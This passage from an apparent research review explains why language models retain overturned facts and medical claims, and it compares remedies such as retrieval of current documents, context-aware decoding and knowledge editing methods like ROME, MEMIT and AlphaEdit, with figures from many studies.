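Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked inside four smaller models for the same conflict, using 8,746 changes of office holder, from heads of state to football coaches. They kept only the cases in which a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the question included a date. In 4.1% to 10.3% of these, the model preferred the older name without a date and the newer name with one. Across all the changes, the models preferred the older name 53% to 54% of the time, only slightly more than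 chance. For many of these posts, the models probably knew neither name well.

In the conflict cases, the team ran the dated question, copied the activations from one layer of the model into a run of the undated question, and checked the answer. At the best layer, this changed the preferred name in 72% to 85% of cases. For the Llama model, the best layer was the last of 32, where the activations already largely determine the answer, so this result is weak evidence of where the preference arises. In a second, more informative test, the team added the average change that a date produces in the activations. This switched 29% to 62% of cases to the newer name, compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size. The preference therefore seems to have a partly consistent form inside the model, and a date can shift it.

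The conflict is much more common in some recent, larger models. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that at least 20 knew about the reform. When asked which province an old address was in, with no date given, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in 11% of their answers or fewer. When the question added only a date after the reform, six of the 20 gave the new province every time.

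The position of the date mattered. With reasoning turned off and today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

Some of these answers may come from a reasonable reading of the question, since an address in an abolished district suggests the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used ward names that are valid today, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly gave the new province first, but a DeepSeek model still gave the old one for 82% of the names that had existed before the reform. These tests also involve facts that changed, whereas a medical reversal shows that a claim was wrong all along. People may keep publishing an overturned claim for years, so a recent date in the question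 may not favour the current claim as strongly as it would for a fact that changed.

### Adding a claim without displacing the old one

Training a model on a new statement makes that statement more probable in contexts like the one where it appeared. Probabilities add up to one, so the old answer becomes less probable there. But the training loss doesn't require the old answer to become less probable in other contexts.

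Controlled experiments show that the effect of a single text can be small and temporary. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages of invented facts, such as the politics of a government on Mars. Each passage immediately raised the probability the models assigned to its facts, but that probability fell as training continued on other text, quickly at first and then more slowly. The models forgot paraphrased passages more slowly than exact repeats.

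Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold. If a fact reappears too rarely, the model loses the gain from one appearance before the next and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. If they are right, training would keep reinforcing a widely repeated old claim while the model forgot a rarely mentioned correction. The threshold remains a hypothesis. The experiment also used invented facts, which had no older version to compete with, so it better explains why models may fail to learn corrections than why they keep old claims.

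Training on new text can also change what a model says about unrelated subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 unusual texts, one at a time. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin. Three presentations of a text were enough to cause this spillover, which occurred mostly when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training. A correction that the model considers very improbable may therefore affect answers to unrelated questions and still leave the old claim in some answers that should have changed.

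Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce the spillover. Rewriting the text to lead up to the surprising word gradually cut the spillover by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2, and by 50% in the Gemma and Llama models. Discarding the largest 8% of weight changes cut it by 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still learned the text.

The second method also indicates how widely a model stores what it learns. PaLM 2 retained the text when the team kept only the largest 15% of the changes, and also when they discarded the largest 8%. The weights that changed most were therefore enough to retain the text, but not necessary. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that copying activations worked nearly equally well across 6 to 14 neighbouring layers. Neither study examined a medical claim that a model had learned from thousands of articles, but both make it doubtful that such a claim is stored in one place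 where someone could delete it.

An old claim is also present in related facts that the model learned separately. Before the reform, Vietnam had 10,035 wards, and the model learned a small part of the old map from any text that placed one of them in its old province. The related facts for tight glucose control are the dependent claims in its correction record, such as quality scores. A report of NICE-SUGAR contradicts the premise of these claims without mentioning them.

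### Learning the headline but not its consequences

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the model improved most on sentences it had seen word for word, less on paraphrases, and least on questions that required it to combine several sentences. A model may therefore be able to repeat a correction well before it can work out what follows from it.

The Vietnamese results show the same gap in a finished model. Without any hint about the reform, GPT-6 correctly named the new province for each of the 29 old provinces that had merged into a province with a different name. That is enough to work out the new province of every ward in them. Yet when asked about those wards, GPT-6 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of its answers. It did much better when the question mentioned the reform, which suggests that it could draw the conclusion but usually didn't unless prompted.

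Models can also miss details that don't follow from the correction. When the reform was mentioned, GPT-6 gave the correct new name for 40% of renamed wards and Claude Opus 5.5 for 65%. Those names can't be deduced from the list of merged provinces, so the models had to learn each one separately. A tester should check that a detail follows from a correction before counting a wrong answer as a failure to apply that correction.

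Frequency may explain part of the gap in medicine too. Articles about NICE-SUGAR report more deaths with tight control, so a question that names the trial resembles text containing the current claim. A request for insulin orders resembles old hospital protocols, many of which contain the 80 to 110 range. A model trained on both would describe the trial correctly and then write the wrong orders. This explanation is plausible, but these experiments did not test it on clinical tasks.

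### Which human explanations apply to models

People with incomes and reputations to protect write much of the text that a language model learns from, although the model itself has neither. A model trained on the vitamin E literature, for example, would learn the defences that authors kept publishing after the trials as well as the refutation.

Language models probably keep overturned claims partly because the literature is slow to drop them. The citation studies show that overturned claims persist in print, and the training experiments show that repetition affects what a model learns. The evidence lacks a study that follows one medical claim from the articles, through the training data, to a model's answers.

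| Explanation for clinicians | Does it apply to models? |
|---|---|
| They haven't heard about the reversal | Yes, if the training data lacked it or mentioned it too rarely. A clinician may hear about it next week, but the model's weights stay the same until someone changes them. |
| The literature still favours the old claim | Yes, and perhaps more strongly, because training doesn't rank sources by quality. |
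| They remember a correction but still reason from the old information | The behaviour is similar. There is no evidence that the mechanism is the same. |
| Written protocols keep the practice going | Partly. Old protocols in the training data teach the model to write similar ones. |
| Starting a practice is easier than stopping one | Only in outcome. Training adds new text without erasing the old, whereas a doctor may feel that stopping a drug means withholding care. |
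| They want a second trial before changing | No. Next-token training doesn't assess whether the evidence is sufficient. |
| Income and professional pride | Only through the authors whose work the model learns from. |

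## Overriding the old claim with current documents at answer time

The quickest way to correct a model is retrieval override, which puts the current claim in the model's input. It is a use of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A new guideline can take effect the day somebody adds it to the document collection, and removing it is just as easy.

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, measured how much current documents help. They tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 630 patient cases for which *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, had changed its advice between December 2025 and September 2026. Without documents, the models followed the new advice in 70.9% of answers on average. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the updated guidance directly added 15.0. Every model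 scored lower when given the superseded edition than when given no documents.

The right document therefore helps a lot, but search captured less than a third of that benefit, and the wrong document did harm. A Gemini model graded the answers and agreed with physicians on 89% of 200 treatment plans. The team had tuned the grader's instructions on those same 200 plans, so it may agree less often on new cases.

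### Five steps from question to answer

Suppose a doctor asks for insulin orders for a ventilated patient. A system using retrieval override goes through five steps, and a failure at any of them can leave the old blood sugar target of 80 to 110 mg/dL in the answer.

1. The system decides whether to search. A model that gives "80 to 110" a high probability may simply answer.
2. It looks for documents. If the search query contains the phrase "tight glucose protocol", old hospital protocols will match it best.
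3. It ranks what it found by relevance, date and authority. A web page from 2026 may contain a protocol from 2004.
4. It places the top passages in the input. The passage that reports the reversal may miss the cut, or sit next to several that repeat the old target.
5. The model writes the answer. It may follow its weights or an outdated passage, or give the new target without its conditions.

Bergamaschi and colleagues ran a search for every case, so their results don't show how often a model would have searched on its own. Anyone deploying a model can also require a search on subjects with known reversals, so the search doesn't depend on the model detecting that its knowledge is out of date.

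### Finding the right document

In another part of the study, the models chose up to five documents from a catalogue of 354 titles. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right one for 97.3% of treatment questions, where the patient's condition was usually known, but for only 56.1% of questions that asked what the condition might be. A model can therefore easily miss a correction filed under one diagnosis when the user describes only symptoms.

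The right version also depends on where the patient is. Without documents, the same models scored 11.1 points higher on cases judged by American guidance than on matching cases judged by international guidance. Some answers used British terms but applied criteria more typical of the United States.

Even the right document can be too long for a model to use well. On the study's main set of 3,200 cases, all seven models did better with a condensed extract than with the full text, which covers many kinds of patient at once. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.2% with the right extract and 83.1% without documents. The advantage of extracts may be overstated, because the team generated the test cases from those same extracts. Still, a short correction record is probably better input than an 80-page guideline.

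### Why ranking by date is not enough

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a collection holds both old and current documents. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 to produce 96,124 questions whose answers had changed, then built a search engine covering every version of the articles.

When the search engine ranked by relevance alone, its top five results included a document with the current answer for 87.1% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88.4%. Two versions of an article may differ by only a few words, so both match the question about equally well. Software that matches texts by meaning had the same problem. The better of two such programs found more of both the current and the outdated passages.

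Penalizing older documents reduced outdated hits from 88.4% to 49.5%, but it also reduced current hits from 87.1% to 70.2%, probably because an old page can still be correct.

That side effect matters more for reversals than for ordinary changes of fact. The NICE-SUGAR trial dates from 2009, and a ranking by date would put it below any recent page that still recommends tight control. It is safer to label each document as current or superseded and to leave out the superseded ones when the question is about present practice. Somebody has to maintain the labels, but the correction record already contains the information needed. Labels also help the model, as Gracia found with legal passages.

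### Old and current passages side by side

Ouyang and colleagues then skipped the search and chose the passages themselves. Each correct answer scored 1, each admission of uncertainty 0 and each wrong answer −1, with the average expressed as a percentage. Given one current passage and one irrelevant passage, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.1. Increasing the number of irrelevant passages to six lowered the score only to 88.0, but replacing them with one outdated passage lowered it to 73.0.

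This happened even though the prompt included today's date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. The order of the passages made a large difference, but the direction of the effect varied between models.

| Order of one current and one outdated passage | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By relevance | 73.0 | 50.9 | 33.9 |
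| Newest first | 83.9 | 55.6 | 7.8 |
| Oldest first | 61.0 | 44.6 | 61.5 |

Putting the newest passage first helped both Llama models but nearly ruined the Qwen model's answers. Developers who can't keep outdated passages out of the input should therefore test passage order on the model they use, and again whenever they change models.

Giving the models only an outdated passage was worse than giving them no useful passage. They often gave the old answer confidently, whereas they tended to admit they didn't know when the input contained neither the old nor the new answer.

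Models sometimes used a passage even when they identified it as outdated. When Llama 3.1 70B correctly judged one passage current and the other outdated, 4.2% of its answers were wrong. When it identified the outdated passage but did not identify the current one as current, 35.9% were wrong. A warning that a passage is outdated should therefore also state clearly what now applies.

The models are from 2024, and newer ones probably handle dates better. The two versions of each article were also unusually alike, which made them harder to tell apart than an old hospital protocol and a new guideline would be. But outdated documents also hurt the performance of all seven recent Gemini models, so newer models still have the problem.

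### When the document contradicts the weights

Even with a single, correct document in the input, a model may not follow it. Early experiments on this produced results that look contradictory.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name. One passage then reported that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The team summarised such results with the memorisation ratio

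M = p₀ ÷ (p₀ + p₁)

where p₀ is the share of answers that give the original name and p₁ the share that give the substitute. A model that always follows the passage scores 0. A model trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time, and one trained on general questions up to 20%. The ratio was higher for questions seen in training, and it rose with the size of the model.

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got almost the opposite result in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* by using a different kind of passage. They pointed out that swapping names produces odd text, such as a passage that puts the Washington Monument in London, so they had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting the contrary answer instead. When GPT-4 was given two such passages and nothing else, its memorisation ratio was only 8.9%.

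The rate at which GPT-4 kept its original answer rose to 65.4% when the input held one passage that contradicted that answer and one that supported it. With two contradicting passages and one supporting passage, the rate was still 50.3%. It reached about 80% for the best-known subjects, where a model has probably seen the old answer most often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) similarly reconciles the early findings by considering the quality of the evidence and whether the input holds one source or several that disagree.

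This means that even one old document repeating an overturned claim can give the model something to cite for the answer it already favours. In the experiment, GPT-4 had itself written the passage that agreed with it, which may have made the effect stronger than an ordinary web page would.

### A model that yields to every document

These experiments count following the document as success, but a document can be wrong. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested both correct and incorrect documents with 1,294 questions, including 249 on drug doses. They altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts, then looked at cases where either the document or the model's own answer was right, but not both.

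| Model | Took the answer from a correct document | Kept its own correct answer against a wrong document | Took the answer from a wrong document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 32.7% | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 58.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 23.7% | 62.6% |

Claude Opus accepted correct documents as often as GPT-4o did, but adopted errors from incorrect documents half as often. A model can therefore get better at rejecting bad documents without also rejecting more good ones.

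Models were less likely to accept a document's figure when its error was large. GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, while the reference gave 30. It accepted a document that gave 30 and an altered one that gave 45, but rejected one that gave 300. Models were also more likely to accept the document's figure when they had given their own answer a low probability. Neither tendency offers much protection against overturned claims like the blood sugar target of 80 to 110, which doctors adopted because it was plausible.

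The ClashEval figures allow a rough calculation of when a developer should force a model to obey. Suppose the document is right in a share r of the conflicts and the model in the rest. A model that always obeys is right r of the time, while GPT-4o left to itself is right

0.903r + 0.327(1 − r)

of the time. The two are equal when r is about 0.77. For Claude Opus, the break-even point is about 0.86. Forced obedience therefore makes sense for a small collection that experts have checked, where documents should be right far more often than that. It is a poor policy for open web search on subjects where old protocols still circulate. Newer models will have different break-even points, and the better a model is at spotting errors, the higher the standard its documents have to meet.

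More recent models still err in both directions, even when told which source to use. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model believed by asking in several ways, then supplied passages that agreed or disagreed. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its belief in an implausible way than if it agreed. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contrary one and 33.7% with a plausible contrary one.

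Repeating a contrary passage also made models rely on it about as much as adding an explanation did. When models still made errors, they tended to favour the answer that appeared more often. Old claims pose a particular risk because they tend to have more copies online. Removing near-duplicates before adding documents to the input should help, though the study did not test this.

The same conflict can distort the grading of a correction. When GPT-4o judged whether answers matched a given key, its agreement with a human annotator was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two humans, where 1 is perfect agreement. It marked one answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, even though the answer matched the key. The check covered only 50 examples, but a grader that still relies on the old claim could fail a model for giving the current one.

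*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes existing methods for handling conflicts between documents and a model's weights as biased towards one or the other, with no way to adjust the balance case by case.

### Context-aware decoding

One such remedy changes how the system chooses each word. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every candidate token a raw score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at each step, with and without the document, and combine the two scores:

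combined score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

If α is 0, the system behaves as usual. A larger α increases the effect of whatever the document changed. Suppose the document states the current claim but the model still slightly prefers the old one:

| | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score with document | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Score without document | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Combined score, α = 0.5 | 1.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.4 | 1.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.8 |

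The document had raised the new answer's score by 0.8 and lowered the old one's by 0.8, and the formula adds half of each change again. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the new answer rises from 45% to 65%. Any α above 0.125 would put the new answer ahead.

The method raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-weight LLaMA model from 9.6% to 37.7% on passages with swapped names, like those Longpre and colleagues used. The model still failed to give the passage's answer most of the time. The larger of two FLAN-T5 models, which already followed passages well, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues used an α of 1 for these tests and found that 0.5 worked well in general.

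The formula favors the document's claim whether or not it is right. If the example is reversed, so that the model has learned the current claim and the document contains the old one, the same arithmetic makes the old claim win. The formula also doesn't resolve a conflict between two passages in the input, because the second run omits both. It roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the model's scores, which someone using a chatbot through its website doesn't have.

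Other researchers have tried adjusting attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads seemed to draw on the document and others on the model's memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work which found that heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer the model reliably.

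### Applying only part of a revision

All of these remedies aim to keep the model from favoring the old claim over the current document. The ChronoEvo results suggest that in medicine a different failure is more common once the model has the right document. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models a clinical question, the earlier recommendation and the relevant text of the updated guideline, with the year of each version, and asked for the recommendation that now applies. The models did not have to search for the update or work out which version was newer.

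GPT-5 then judged each answer on three points. An answer recognised the revision if it reflected the direction of the change. It was clinically correct if it was consistent with the current recommendation. It fully incorporated the revision if it contained every clinically important part, including who the advice applies to, doses, thresholds and the strength of the recommendation.

| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Full incorporation |
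|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3% | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 78.0% | 58.2% |
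| Mistral Small 24B | 91.9% | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Every model recognised far more of the 1,709 revisions than it fully incorporated. Larger models did somewhat better on most measures, but within a model family, size did not significantly narrow the gap. The medical models had no clear advantage.

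About 41.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers did not fully incorporate the new advice, but only 5.9% of all its answers kept outdated content and 4.5% mixed old and new advice. These two faults account for at most a quarter of the shortfall. Most of the rest involved omissions, missing conditions, the wrong group of patients or the wrong strength of recommendation. For example, a model asked about blood sugar might correctly give the target range of 140 to 180 mg/dL but leave out the lower range allowed for some heart surgery patients.

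An answer can omit part of a revision without being clinically incorrect. Two clinicians assessed 300 of the answers and judged that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision. Of those, 61 were clinically incorrect, and the other 83 were incomplete but still consistent with current guidance. Gemma 3 12B had the best clinical score of the open models but one of the lowest scores for full incorporation, so the two scores measure different things.

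Qwen3-4B kept old content more often after some kinds of guideline change than others. It did so in 10.7% of answers when only the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, 10.6% when the advice now applied to more people, 9.2% when it applied to fewer, and 3.0% when the recommendation was wholly new and there was little old advice to keep. When one recommendation replaced another, the model recognised the change in 94.5% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 41.1%. Comparisons between types of change are uncertain because differences in full incorporation across all twelve types were not statistically significant.

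Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over the old recommendation. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share mixing old and new content fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, with an interval for the change from −1.1 to +2.7 points. This small change is consistent with omission being the main fault, because telling a model which source to trust doesn't tell it to include every condition in its answer.

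An instruction might work better if it required the model to state the recommendation's population, threshold, dose, exceptions and strength. A second check could then compare the answer with the document. This study tested neither measure. Shorter recommendations may also help, since long ones were much less likely to appear in full in the answer.

The test's prompt contained the old recommendation, so a model that repeated it may have copied it from the prompt rather than drawn it from its weights. The low rate of outdated content also comes from a task that explicitly asked for an update, and it may not hold when a doctor requests insulin orders without mentioning that anything has changed. The prompt also asked for a direct and concise answer, which may have led models to leave out conditions.

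GPT-5 helped build and grade the test, so errors in its reading of the guidelines could have affected both stages. GPT-5.6 Sol regraded the Qwen3-4B answers and found nearly the same gap, 31.4 points against 32.3, but both graders come from the same developer. The clinicians, a more independent check, were stricter than GPT-5. They found full incorporation in 52.0% of their sample, compared with 57.3% when GPT-5 graded the same sample. Their grades confirm that there is a gap but don't establish its size, because the sample deliberately included extra cases of some difficult types and both clinicians were surgeons.

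### Search agents and past guidelines

ChronoEvo supplied the right document, while the TempoMed benchmark tested models that had to find it. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with and without two agent systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which let the model choose its own searches and read the results before answering. The questions asked what a named guideline recommended in either its current version or an earlier one.

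| Model and tools | Current guideline | Earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

GPT-5 without tools scored higher here than in the benchmark's main test, where it got 70.7%, so scores can only be usefully compared within this table. With 721 questions, chance alone could produce differences of about four points on the current guidelines if the runs were independent. On those questions, only GPT-5 with ToolUniverse clearly improved. GPT-5 with Biomni did no better than GPT-5 without tools, so access to search does not guarantee a more current answer.

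In one failure, the agent found the correct guideline in a database of medical papers, then ran a general web search that brought in other documents, and answered wrongly. The study attributes the error to interference between the sources. One case can't show how common this is, but a single outdated passage did similar damage in the HoH experiments. An agent that has found the authoritative guideline should probably stop searching, or at least keep weaker sources out of the final input.

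The largest gain was on questions about earlier guidelines, which models often know poorly and old documents can supply. Deleting every superseded guideline from the collection would protect answers about current practice, but the model could no longer look up what doctors recommended in 2005. The system should keep the old versions, label each with the years it applied, and retrieve them only when the question is about the past.

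## Editing a single fact in the model's weights

Retrieval override works only if the right document reaches the model. Knowledge editing puts the correction in the weights, so the model can give the current claim without a document. Editing methods can reliably make a small model complete one sentence differently. They are much worse at getting it to use the new claim in open-ended answers, infer what follows from it, and keep its other knowledge, and the old answer can often still be recovered.

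### Locating a fact

Most editing methods derive from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle". The first step is to find where the model retrieves the object.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. To find out which parts matter, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each fact:

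1. They gave it the prompt and recorded all its activations.
2. They added random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. They added the noise again but restored one of the recorded activations. If the answer became more probable again, that activation helped to recall it.

Across 1,000 facts in the GPT-2 XL model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect came mostly from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these parts recall facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's name.

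### The rank-one change

ROME treats one matrix in such a layer, W, as a store that turns a key into a value. The key k is a list of numbers representing the subject, and the value Wk is what the layer recalls about it. The editor computes k by averaging the layer's activations at the end of the subject's name over 50 random openings. It then searches for a new value v that makes the model produce the new object, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". Finally, it replaces W with

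W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the new value and the one the layer now gives. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of one vector. The divisor is a number that makes W′k equal to v.

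A two-dimensional example shows how the edit affects other facts. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 1). Before the edit, the layer outputs (1, 0) for this key, so the gap between the new value and that output is (−1, 1). For any other key, the edit adds (−1, 1) multiplied by that key's overlap with (1, 0), which here is its first number.

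Now take the key (0.6, 0.8), which the editor never mentioned. Its overlap is 0.6, so its value moves from (0.6, 0.8) to

(0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1.4)

The shift helps the edit generalise if that key represents the same subject in other words, but is an unwanted side effect if it represents a different subject. Both effects come from the same overlap, and the formula doesn't specify which keys should move.

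On a standard test of 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. But it edits one fact at a time and in one direction only, and Meng and colleagues had not tested it on numerical beliefs. A single edit can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, but affected two newer models only slightly.

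### Protecting the other facts

ROME's successor MEMIT, from 2023, inserts thousands of facts at once. Let K₁ hold the keys of the facts to change and V₁ their new values, and let K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values to preserve. The editor looks for the change Δ that minimises

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term measures how far the edited facts are from their new values, and the second measures how far the other facts have moved. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that this expression covers the main methods. MEMIT balances the two terms, while ROME in effect makes λ₁ infinite, so the edited fact must match its new value exactly.

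*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes λ₂ infinite instead, so edits must leave the preserved facts unchanged. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component, and projects every change onto those directions, called the null space of K₀. Multiplying a preserved key by such a change gives zero or nearly zero, because the method treats very small numbers as zero when it finds the null space.

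If (0.6, 0.8) is a key to preserve in the example above, the projected edit adds (−1, 1) times a different overlap, the key's first number minus 0.75 times its second. For (1, 0) the overlap is still 1, so the edit works. For (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so that key's output doesn't change. But the output for (0, 1), which the original edit didn't change, is now (0.75, 0.25). (This leaves out a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep changes small.) A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid such conflicts, but the protection covers only what the preserved keys represent.

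After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited facts and 94.2% of rewordings, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. The model's score on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5 before editing to 67.9 after AlphaEdit.

The projection may be a disadvantage when a claim has been overturned. If the preserved facts include conclusions that people drew from the old claim, the method will preserve those conclusions too.

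### Keeping edits in a separate memory

Other editing methods leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections separately. When a question resembles a stored edit, the system applies that edit. Otherwise, the model runs as before. This limits unintended changes to other answers, but the system has to identify which questions an edit applies to.

*MEMOIR* (2025) reports the following scores after 15,000 edits to Llama 3, where 1 is perfect:

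| Method | Edited fact | Reworded question | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR all use added memory. GRACE retains nearly every edit but often fails to apply it when a question is reworded. This is a serious flaw for a correction that doctors need, because they will ask about it in their own words.

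Storage is the other constraint. Edits that share a fixed space compete for it, while giving each edit its own space makes the memory grow with every correction. *LadderEdit* (2026) first stores each edit in full, then compresses it to a rough version and restores detail only when tests show the model needs it. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) presents LightEdit, which selects the relevant edits for each question and adjusts how the model chooses its words. Its accuracy hardly fell with up to 5,000 edits.

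*SCAN* (2026) points out that changing a layer's weights has the same effect as adding a particular vector to the layer's output. An editor can therefore add the vector directly while the model is answering, and switch it off when it isn't needed.

### Near-perfect scores and free answers

Many of the high scores come from tests that help the model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected real questions that models had answered wrongly, used six editing methods to insert the right answers, and let the models respond as they would to a user. On Llama 2 7B, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

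Yang and colleagues traced most of the gap to two habits in the older tests. One is teacher forcing. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test program supplies "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next word, even if the model would have written something else, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. The other is cutting the model's answer to the length of the correct one. When they let the edited models finish, some repeated Röntgen's name over and over, and one added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

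Cutting answers to the right length made the larger difference. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, a grader accepted 95.4% of the cut answers but only 47.8% of those the model ended by itself. ROME had changed how the answer began, but what followed was often wrong or irrelevant. In an insulin order, a correct target followed by a wrong dose would still be dangerous.

The next table gives the success rates for Llama 3 8B. The last column uses 1,000 questions that every model in the study got wrong before editing, with the edits made one after another.

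| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, free answer | After 1,000 edits, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (further training on the new fact) | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

The memory-based methods lost the most, so a strong result like GRACE's in the MEMOIR test is weak evidence of how it would answer a user. These figures predate the newest editing methods, such as *EtCon* (2025), which follows a small, localised edit with reinforcement learning on the model's own complete answers. In realistic tests with sequential edits, *EtCon*'s average scores ranged from 44 to 57 out of 100, which is 8 to 39 points above the next best method but still leaves many failures.

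Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that an edited reasoning model could produce the right next word but then return to the outdated fact as it reasoned. Sometimes the model invented an explanation to reconcile the old and new facts. Testers should therefore let the model reason at full length before grading its answer.

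### Decay as edits accumulate

Repeated editing undoes earlier edits and eventually damages the model. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 100 facts in five batches of 20. The first batch initially worked well, but its success rate fell sharply as later batches went in. Ren and colleagues found that 10 ROME edits lowered a reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics by an average of 2.7 points, and 100 reduced it to almost nothing. AlphaEdit left mathematical ability nearly intact.

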